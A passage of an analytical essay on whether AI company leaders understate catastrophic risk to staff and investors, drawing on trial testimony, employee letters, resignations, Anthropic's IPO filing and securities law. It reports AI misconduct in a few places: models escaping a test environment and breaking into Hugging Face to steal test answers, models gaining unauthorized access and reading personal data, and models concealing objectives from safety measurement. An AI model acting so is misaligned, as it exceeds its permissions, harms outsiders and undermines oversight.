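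Several of the people involved testified under oath in 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the rival company xAI. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023, at the time of the dispute, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In it, Sutskever complained that Altman set executives against each other and damaged trust and productivity at the company, not that he understated a risk.

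Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about safety. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. If she was right, Altman made a false statement about a procedure rather than shading a risk estimate. That could have done as much damage, because a model that skips its review may reach the public before anyone has estimated its risk.

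Murati also said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she was describing how he dealt with his executives and did not accuse him of giving them different estimates of how dangerous a model was.

Witnesses who risk prosecution for perjury have more reason to be accurate than podcast guests, but they may still have had reasons to present Altman badly. Murati and Sutskever both went on to run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. The accounts also aren't fully independent, because Sutskever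 and Murati had both complained about Altman before the board fired him.

The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his colleagues.

### Resignations and complaints in 2024 and 2025

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Leike was in a good position to see how much support his team got. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. They disagreed about priorities, but Leike did not accuse Altman of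 hiding a higher estimate of the risk.

A month later, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about risks up to and including human extinction. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signers wrote that AI companies held important information about the risks of their systems. They did not think all of the companies could be "relied upon to share it voluntarily".

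This complaint is closer to shading than Leike's, because withholding information about a risk can make it look smaller. But the signers gave no example of a company whose private estimate was higher than its public one. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving so few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made a single specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. According to him, some staff thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this.

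The complaint looked stronger two years later, when *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed the deployment of GPT-4 in India, apparently the same episode, among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. Even so, releasing a model without proper testing breaks a safety procedure but doesn't necessarily mean the company told anyone that the risk was lower than it believed.

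Platformer suggested that the signers may have been vague because they had signed agreements that restricted what they could say, including non-disparagement terms at OpenAI. If so, we can infer little from the lack of detail about whether they had anything to reveal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. Quartz reported that Kokotajlo had left because he lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly" once it came close to building AI as capable as people. That was a forecast of the company's behavior, and someone could share it while accepting every risk estimate the company had published.

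In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two economists had left OpenAI as the company became more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of its economic research. If the economists were right, OpenAI was engaging in selective emphasis. However, the research was about matters such as jobs, not catastrophes, and a company that keeps a bad finding from the public may still show it to its own leaders.

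### The July 2026 letter

The next large statement by employees had their leaders' support. On July 28, 2026, staff of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

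*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet, and people disagree about what they wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter showed unmistakably that many employees were "terrified". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed it, wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was what the letter was for. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

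All three may be right about different signers. The request did not include a probability of disaster, so someone who put the risk at 1% and wanted a precaution could sign it, as could someone who put the risk at 50%. The letter is good evidence that concern was widespread and that some leaders shared it. It is not evidence of whether leaders had been frank with their staff, because signing did not require a view on that.

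About 24% of the first-day signers were anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. Signing by name is easier when your chief executive has signed too, and this letter made no complaint about employers. It is more surprising that 267 people still withheld their names. They may have worried about colleagues, future employers or public attention, but the list does not include their reasons.

### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

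Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed the July letter. Six weeks later, on September 8, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

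Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2023 and, according to TechSpot, moved to Anthropic in July 2026, but he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. On either account, he had little time to learn what Anthropic's executives said in private. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not among those who assessed the models' dangers.

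Coxon did not claim that OpenAI's leaders had misled their staff. His comparison would matter for shading if the leaders' reassurances had made staff less worried, but OpenAI may have hired people who were less worried to begin with, or its staff may have seen the same evidence and judged it less alarming. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

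Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was afraid it would have to cut corners later. He thought people at the company sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. This suggests that leaders could also make their company's work look acceptable by exaggerating how reckless its rivals are. Stopping would then seem more dangerous, even if the leaders did not understate the risk from their own models. Coxon was tentative about this, and the fear he described may have been sincere.

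Coxon's strongest claim about shading was that executives sounded more sensible in the press than they did in private. Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and confirmed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, but he did not describe any executive hiding that belief. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

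The replies came quickly, from people who worked together and could see one another's posts. Lichtenberg explains that a belief can gain support because people keep hearing it, a process Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Hubinger and Marks had relevant expertise and put their names to their views, so their support is some evidence, but three colleagues who agree with a post that millions have read provide less evidence than three people who reached the same view separately.

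Critics also suspected coordination, because 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him. People who resign with a public message commonly brief a newspaper in advance, as paddo points out, and planning the publicity doesn't make the message less accurate.

#### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic told CBS News that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This is compatible with Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, since safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry and still be inadequate. Someone who read only the company's statement would probably feel safer than someone who read only Hubinger's. The company's statement may therefore be a case of selective emphasis, though it was a short reply to a journalist and Anthropic did not stop Hubinger from speaking.

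Amodei also departed from the company's reassuring line. On September 12 he published an essay that called for AI companies to pace their work, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", while Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Coxon also thought that a private company should not be making such decisions. Because he and his former chief executive viewed the danger similarly but disagreed about what to do, Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders understated the risk.

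#### Whether senior staff worry more

Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Feynman found the reverse at NASA. If Marks is right, either bad news is reaching the leaders of AI companies or they are worried for reasons of their own.

One possible reason is that senior staff see results from unreleased models before others do. Many of them also chose to work on AI years ago, when few people took it seriously and fear of powerful AI was one reason to join. They would be more worried than recent recruits even if nobody had passed warnings up to them. Marks gave no figures, and "senior" could mean experienced researchers more than executives.

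A company whose leaders are more worried than its staff could still have a problem with candour, as Nokia did. But the same gap can exist when leaders speak openly, if staff don't believe them or don't think much about the subject. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing what the leaders had told staff, which Marks did not discuss.

### The November 2026 report

Two months after Marks wrote, a second *Scoop* in Axios (Mills, 2026) gave a less flattering picture of executives. It drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared executives would choose profits over safety, and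 several felt executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

An executive who is out of touch is mistaken, not dishonest. Managers could have softened the researchers' warnings before they reached executives, which would fit the software studies, or the executives could have heard the warnings in full and found them less convincing. Since the employees themselves disagreed about whether the problem was fixable, some of those who called executives out of touch may simply have disagreed with them about that. The fear that executives will put profits first is a prediction about their choices, and it could come true without anyone shading an estimate.

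An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson addressed whether their company's executives understood the risks as well as its researchers did.

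Marks and the unnamed employees may have been talking about different people, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. A company's most senior scientists can be its most worried employees while its commercial executives are among the least worried. The internal models also improved between September and November, so researchers who work with them every day may have become more alarmed before executives did.

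Readers can't judge how well placed the unnamed employees were, because Mills did not report how many of the sources made the remark about executives, what jobs they did or which company they worked for. When Axios covered Coxon's resignation in September, it had been talking to dozens of people at the companies for months. It called insiders' vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore them. Amodei publicly disputed another Axios story the day after the November report (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). That story was about handing decisions over to AI, so his objection doesn't show that the report about executives was wrong.

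### What leaders tell the public and their staff

The best evidence against widespread shading is that leaders of these companies say alarming things in public. In July 2026 Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei said that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He had given Axios journalists similar warnings for years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

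OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more specifically that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

Employees read the news, so leaders who say such things to journalists can hardly tell staff that advanced AI is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore unlikely to keep up morale by denying the long-term danger altogether, but they could still shade their risk estimates more mildly. None of these four statements included a probability, so a leader who privately put the chance of catastrophe at either 5% or 40% could have made any of them. Leaders can also be frank about future systems while playing down the risk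 from the models they are about to release.

One argument that executives make shows how this could happen. Nolan reported that executives of both companies had claimed that more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each failure does three times as much harm. The expected harm is then

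0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was before

A leader who told staff only that the new model misbehaves half as often would be telling the truth but giving the impression that a growing risk was shrinking.

Critics also compare what leaders say with what their companies lobby for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused tech companies of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such lobbying could mean that the company's leaders are less worried than they claim, or that they are as worried as they claim but think these particular laws would not help. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

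Amodei himself has made a broader accusation, telling CBS News in September 2026, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. The accusation is striking because he runs one of the largest AI companies. But he was also contrasting his company's openness with its competitors' behavior when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a charge against a whole industry isn't evidence of who lied or what they privately believed.

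#### Altman's memos to staff

In a leaked memo from November 2025, Altman warned OpenAI's staff that Google's progress could bring economic headwinds for the company and told them to expect a rough period. In another, from December, he declared a "code red" and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. These memos are evidence that Altman does not habitually hide bad news from staff, since a leader who always put morale first would not have written them.

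These memos are weak evidence about how he handles news of danger. Hearing that a competitor is catching up gives staff a reason to work harder on the product, while hearing that the product may be catastrophic gives them a reason to question whether they should work on it at all. The economic models of reassurance predict that a leader would share the first kind of news and be tempted to hold back the second. Comparable memos about a failed safety test or a rising risk estimate would be much better evidence.

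The memos also show that what a chief executive writes to staff may soon appear in newspapers. A leader who expects leaks will tell employees only what investors and journalists can safely read. If the internal and public versions of an estimate match, the leader may be either honest or careful with everyone. Conversations with a few colleagues would be more revealing, and Coxon said he had heard conversations of this kind.

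### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest or talk to reporters are likely to be more worried, more frustrated with their leaders or more willing to take risks than colleagues who say nothing. Even if many people speak out or resign, we learn little about what most staff think.

Suppose two companies employ 10,000 people between them, and one in ten of those who think executives are out of touch will talk to a reporter. If 3% of staff hold that view, that is 300 people, and the reporter can find 30 sources. If 60% hold it, the reporter could find 600 but might well stop at 30. The article would then cite the same number of sources whether few of the staff held the view or most of them did.

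The silence of other employees is also hard to interpret. Platformer wrote in 2024 that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content, and that the company's commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions of dollars. Employees with that much at stake have a reason to protect the company's reputation, whatever they think of its leaders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Others who felt similarly constrained may have stayed and said less than they believed.

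Giving up pay can also make a critic more believable. Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which his criticism could have made less valuable. Most researchers who resigned over safety before him had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. Some critics also joined companies that could gain from their criticism, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, a competitor of the company he had criticized.

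Public support for a leader can be misleading too, because employees may give it for reasons other than trust. When the board fired Altman in 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of lying, signed it too, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that the company's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

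An anonymous survey of all staff would avoid most of these problems if contented employees answered it too. It could ask people for their own estimate of a particular risk, the estimate they think their chief executive privately holds, and the one they remember the chief executive giving them. Comparing employees' own estimates by rank would test Marks's claim that senior employees are more concerned. If staff consistently thought the chief executive's private estimate was higher than the stated one, they would suspect shading, whereas if they thought the two were the same but far too low, they would consider the executive out of touch. Comparing their guesses with a private estimate that the chief executive wrote down before the survey would show whether they were right.

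## What investors are told about catastrophic risk

Chief executives are rarely sued for understating a danger when they talk to staff, but understating it to people who are buying shares can cost the company billions of dollars and make the chief executive personally liable. If legal penalties make leaders more honest about risk, the effect should show in an S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public. In its S-1, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but gave no probability.

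### What the law requires

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, known as risk factors. The rules discourage generic warnings that could apply to any company. If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required, or one that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, while its directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. (State laws against false statements about catastrophic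 risk are separate.)

#### Materiality

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test is harder to apply to an event that may never happen. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of Basic, a company that had publicly denied holding merger talks while it was holding them. Shareholders who sold before the merger said the denials had cost them money. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough.

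Take a company that will be worth $1.5 trillion if it avoids disaster, and suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster wipes out its whole value. The expected loss is

0.10 × $1.5 trillion = $150 billion

That is surely material. Even a one-in-1,000 chance gives an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The Court set no numerical cut-off, but investors would want to know about a risk of losing the entire company even if it weren't very likely.

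The risk of extinction affects investment choices differently from a risk to one company, because extinction would destroy the investors too. Suppose $100 of the company's shares will be worth $110 next year if nothing goes wrong, while $100 of government bonds will be worth $104. If there is a 10% chance of an accident that ruins only this company, the shares are worth $99 on average and the bonds are still worth $104, so bonds are the better investment. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone dies, the shares are worth $99 on average and the bonds $93.60, so the shares are the better investment, as they would be with no risk.

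Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He called extinction a major concern for society but wouldn't sell shares because of it alone, since money would be a low priority for anyone after a catastrophe. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI wrote that a warning of extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error", and that good lawyers could argue for either.

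The law gives companies a strong reason to warn investors about catastrophes after which shareholders could still sue, but much less reason to be accurate about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

#### Opinions and forecasts

A risk estimate is an opinion, and in Omnicare (2015) the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its filing that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

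Suppose an AI company wrote in its prospectus, "We believe the catastrophic risk from our models is low." If its leaders privately thought the risk was high, the statement would be false. If they believed it but had done no testing, or knew that most of their safety researchers disagreed, it could be misleading. They probably wouldn't have to mention one dissenter. The Court said that a company need not disclose a junior lawyer's doubt that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. The same could apply to a lone researcher's warning about a danger, even if the researcher is right.

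Companies that are already public get extra legal protection for their forecasts. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue over a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of public forecasts for investors to check, and it has a strong incentive to make its prospects sound good. Courts may still dismiss a suit over a forecast in an S-1 if specific warnings surrounded it, so the company's lawyers have another reason to add them.

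### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's SEC filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence about existential risk in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and lists regulators, policymakers and others in the industry as also having raised them. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced" AI could endanger humanity if people develop and run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses it or lets it act with a high degree of autonomy.

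This sentence commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic wrote that people have raised a concern, which is true, but did not write that it shares the concern. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) pointed out that the danger is also conditional on safeguards failing. Critics who treat the sentence as a confession leave out that condition.

Other passages help investors judge whether the condition will hold. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that AI systems are already becoming more autonomous. Together, these passages are more worrying than the famous sentence alone.

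Anthropic also disclosed limits on what it can measure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude writes much of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says it might not notice that its AI development had sped up significantly until afterwards. If the company's tests become less reliable, so will any risk estimates based on them.

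The plainest passages describe past events. Four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

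Lawyers have good reason to be specific about past events, because a company that describes one as a mere possibility can be liable for misleading investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, the shareholders alleged, it already knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. A company can still describe extinction as a possibility, because it has not happened.

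#### Catastrophe as a business problem

The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophic risk as regulatory, reputational and legal risk to the company, and to a large extent Anthropic did. It wrote that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that a serious accident with another developer's AI could turn the public against the whole industry. It told investors that a catastrophe might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

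Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second kind of prospectus for them. The law explains much of the omission, since a prospectus exists to inform potential investors. However, Anthropic did discuss harm to society outside the risk factors section. According to Carpenter, it wrote on page 186 that misaligned AI could "corrupt institutional decision-making" or cause large-scale harm in ways its users can't see or understand.

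### Whether the filing is candid

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing "unusually candid" and Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta, then called Facebook, went public. But length is a poor measure of candour. The second-longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose products are not considered an existential threat. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said sprawling lists of risks are common in such filings.

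In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the same document. He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

Mills and Mowshowitz judge Anthropic's prospectus by different standards. It is far starker than other prospectuses but milder than what the company's own leaders and staff say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Hubinger puts it above 10% for the next decade.

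The phrase "within our organization" is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading, because it would be accurate even if only one junior researcher had raised the concern. This looks like selective emphasis, since an investor who read only the filing might picture a worried minority and not realize that the man running the company shares the concern.

There are two reasons not to call the omission deception. First, Amodei's figure was already public, and courts ask whether an omitted fact would have significantly changed the total mix of information available to investors. Second, his figure, like Hubinger's, covers AI from any developer, so it is not an estimate of the risk from the company whose shares were on sale.

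Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, made a more direct accusation on the day the shares began trading. He said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about AI that improves itself, while privately boasting to prospective investors that such work is their competitive advantage. But Mowshowitz found much the same claim in the public filing. By his account, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic also warned publicly that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It told investors about both the plan and its danger, but not how likely the danger was.

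Amodei's promises are harder to reconcile with the S-1. When the shares began trading, he said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow the frontier of AI on its own. He had also concluded that it would wait for the rest of the industry, except in allowing outside evaluators to work inside the company. These positions may be compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model without slowing down overall. But an investor who heard only the speech would probably expect more caution than one who read the filing.

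### What other developers tell investors

SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in June 2026. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to warn of existential risk in such terms, SpaceX had not done so.

In the risk factors of their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft warned that AI could produce flawed or harmful outputs, be misused, and lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. They did not warn of human extinction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By this comparison, the gap between what a leader says in public and what the company tells investors is wider at Alphabet than at Anthropic. But Hassabis doesn't write Alphabet's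 annual report, and Alphabet's lawyers may think the company's advertising business faces more pressing risks.

OpenAI was still private when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on its share offering. Private companies don't publish a prospectus, although they can be liable for defrauding investors. But for years OpenAI published an unusual notice that investors should treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AI was as capable as people. OpenAI was warning investors about their returns, and the warning would apply even if everything went well.

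### Whether risk factors inform anyone

Accounting researchers have found only partial support for the common assumption that risk factors are boilerplate, which companies copy from one another and investors ignore. In 2014 John Campbell and colleagues examined the risk factors that American companies have had to include in annual reports since 2005. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more of it, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also seemed to take the information into account when valuing shares.

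Specific warnings are more useful than vague ones. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk factors mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the risk of the companies that filed them. By this standard, the account of four models breaking into real systems is probably more useful to an investor than the sentence about humanity.

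Changes in wording can be informative too. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that companies that substantially changed the language of their reports tended to have poor returns afterwards, and that changes to risk factors were especially revealing. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so most investors seem to have missed the changes. Anthropic will now have to publish annual reports. If it strengthens or deletes the sentence about existential risk, readers may learn more from the change than from the original wording.

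All this research concerns ordinary business risks, whose consequences later appear in profits and share prices. Researchers can't check warnings of extinction this way. Readers can also grow tired of them. A month before the filing, the blogger Reece (2026) read a news report of the planned warning. He began his response with "Yawn" and wrote that he increasingly thought the risk to humanity was zero.

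### Why there is no number

A company may have to pay if it leaves out a risk that later comes true, but it pays nothing for listing one that never does. Its lawyers therefore have every reason to include anything that might go wrong, however unlikely.

Giving investors a probability of catastrophe exposes an AI company to more legal risk than a general warning does. Suppose a company writes that there is a 5% chance of an accident that would ruin it, and such an accident happens. Lawyers for the shareholders will search its emails for higher estimates. If they find that several senior researchers had said 15%, they can argue under Omnicare that the company hid facts that conflicted with its stated opinion. The same emails would be much less useful to them if the company had written only that an accident "could" happen, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability. SEC rules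 don't require a number, and volunteering one gives the company no legal protection.

Investors learn nothing about a developer's own risk estimate from a warning that every developer prints, just as staff learn nothing about a project from a leader who says every project is fine. Suppose half of AI developers privately put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half at 20%. An investor who can't tell them apart should assume the average, 10.5%. If only the pessimistic developers print the warning, a reader can infer that the figure is 20%, but if all of them print it, the reader still has only the average.

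Anthropic was the first to print this sentence, so including it showed that its lawyers thought the concern was serious enough to disclose. Later companies may copy it simply because leaving it out would look careless.

Politicians have asked Anthropic for more information. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei on October 27 and asked, among other things, whether the company's safety controls matched its models' capabilities and how going public would affect the risks. She wanted answers by November 3, according to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026). Also on October 27, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or someone had bypassed their safeguards. Such a list would help outsiders estimate the risk themselves, even if no company ever published its own estimate.

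### What the share price can't reveal

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading. Investors had known about the warning for weeks when the banks set the $83 price, so the first-day rise of 17% doesn't measure their reaction to it or show that they judged the risk to be small. The rise was also close to the average for new shares, which Ro gives as about 19%.

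Companies often sell their first shares too cheaply. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, reports Ritter's estimate that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion by underpricing its shares, the most ever, although multiplying the shares sold by the first-day gain gives about $14 billion. A low price also protects against lawsuits. Buyers can't recover damages under Section 11 for losses above the offering price, so anyone who paid $97 has no claim under it unless the shares fall below the offering price of $83. In a 2012 study of prospectuses, Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg found that companies use low prices and fuller disclosure as alternative defences against lawsuits.

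Even a perfectly informed market wouldn't price in the risk of extinction. In the earlier example, an investor who saw a 10% chance that everyone would die still preferred the shares to the bonds. The same investor would prefer them at 1% or at 25%, so people's purchases of Anthropic's shares are almost no evidence of which of those figures they believed.

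## Published risk reports and what outside reviewers found

A reviewer who can read a company's internal documents can compare its private risk estimates with its public ones, whereas share prices show little about how dangerous its leaders think its systems are. Since October 2025 Anthropic has published several risk reports and let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, read fuller versions. In November 2026 this revealed two versions of one estimate, written at the same time for different readers.

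### How Anthropic makes a risk report

Bowman and colleagues wrote the October 2025 pilot report as practice for later obligations under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on August 20 and published the report on October 28, so most of the evidence was more than two months old by then.

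Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they would have directly helped people misuse its models, and others because they were commercially sensitive and not useful enough to the public to justify releasing them. METR, the internal reviewers and Anthropic's technical employees more broadly could all read the full text, and Anthropic asked METR and the internal reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Shading is riskier when so many employees can read the full text, because any of them might notice that the public version was rosier.

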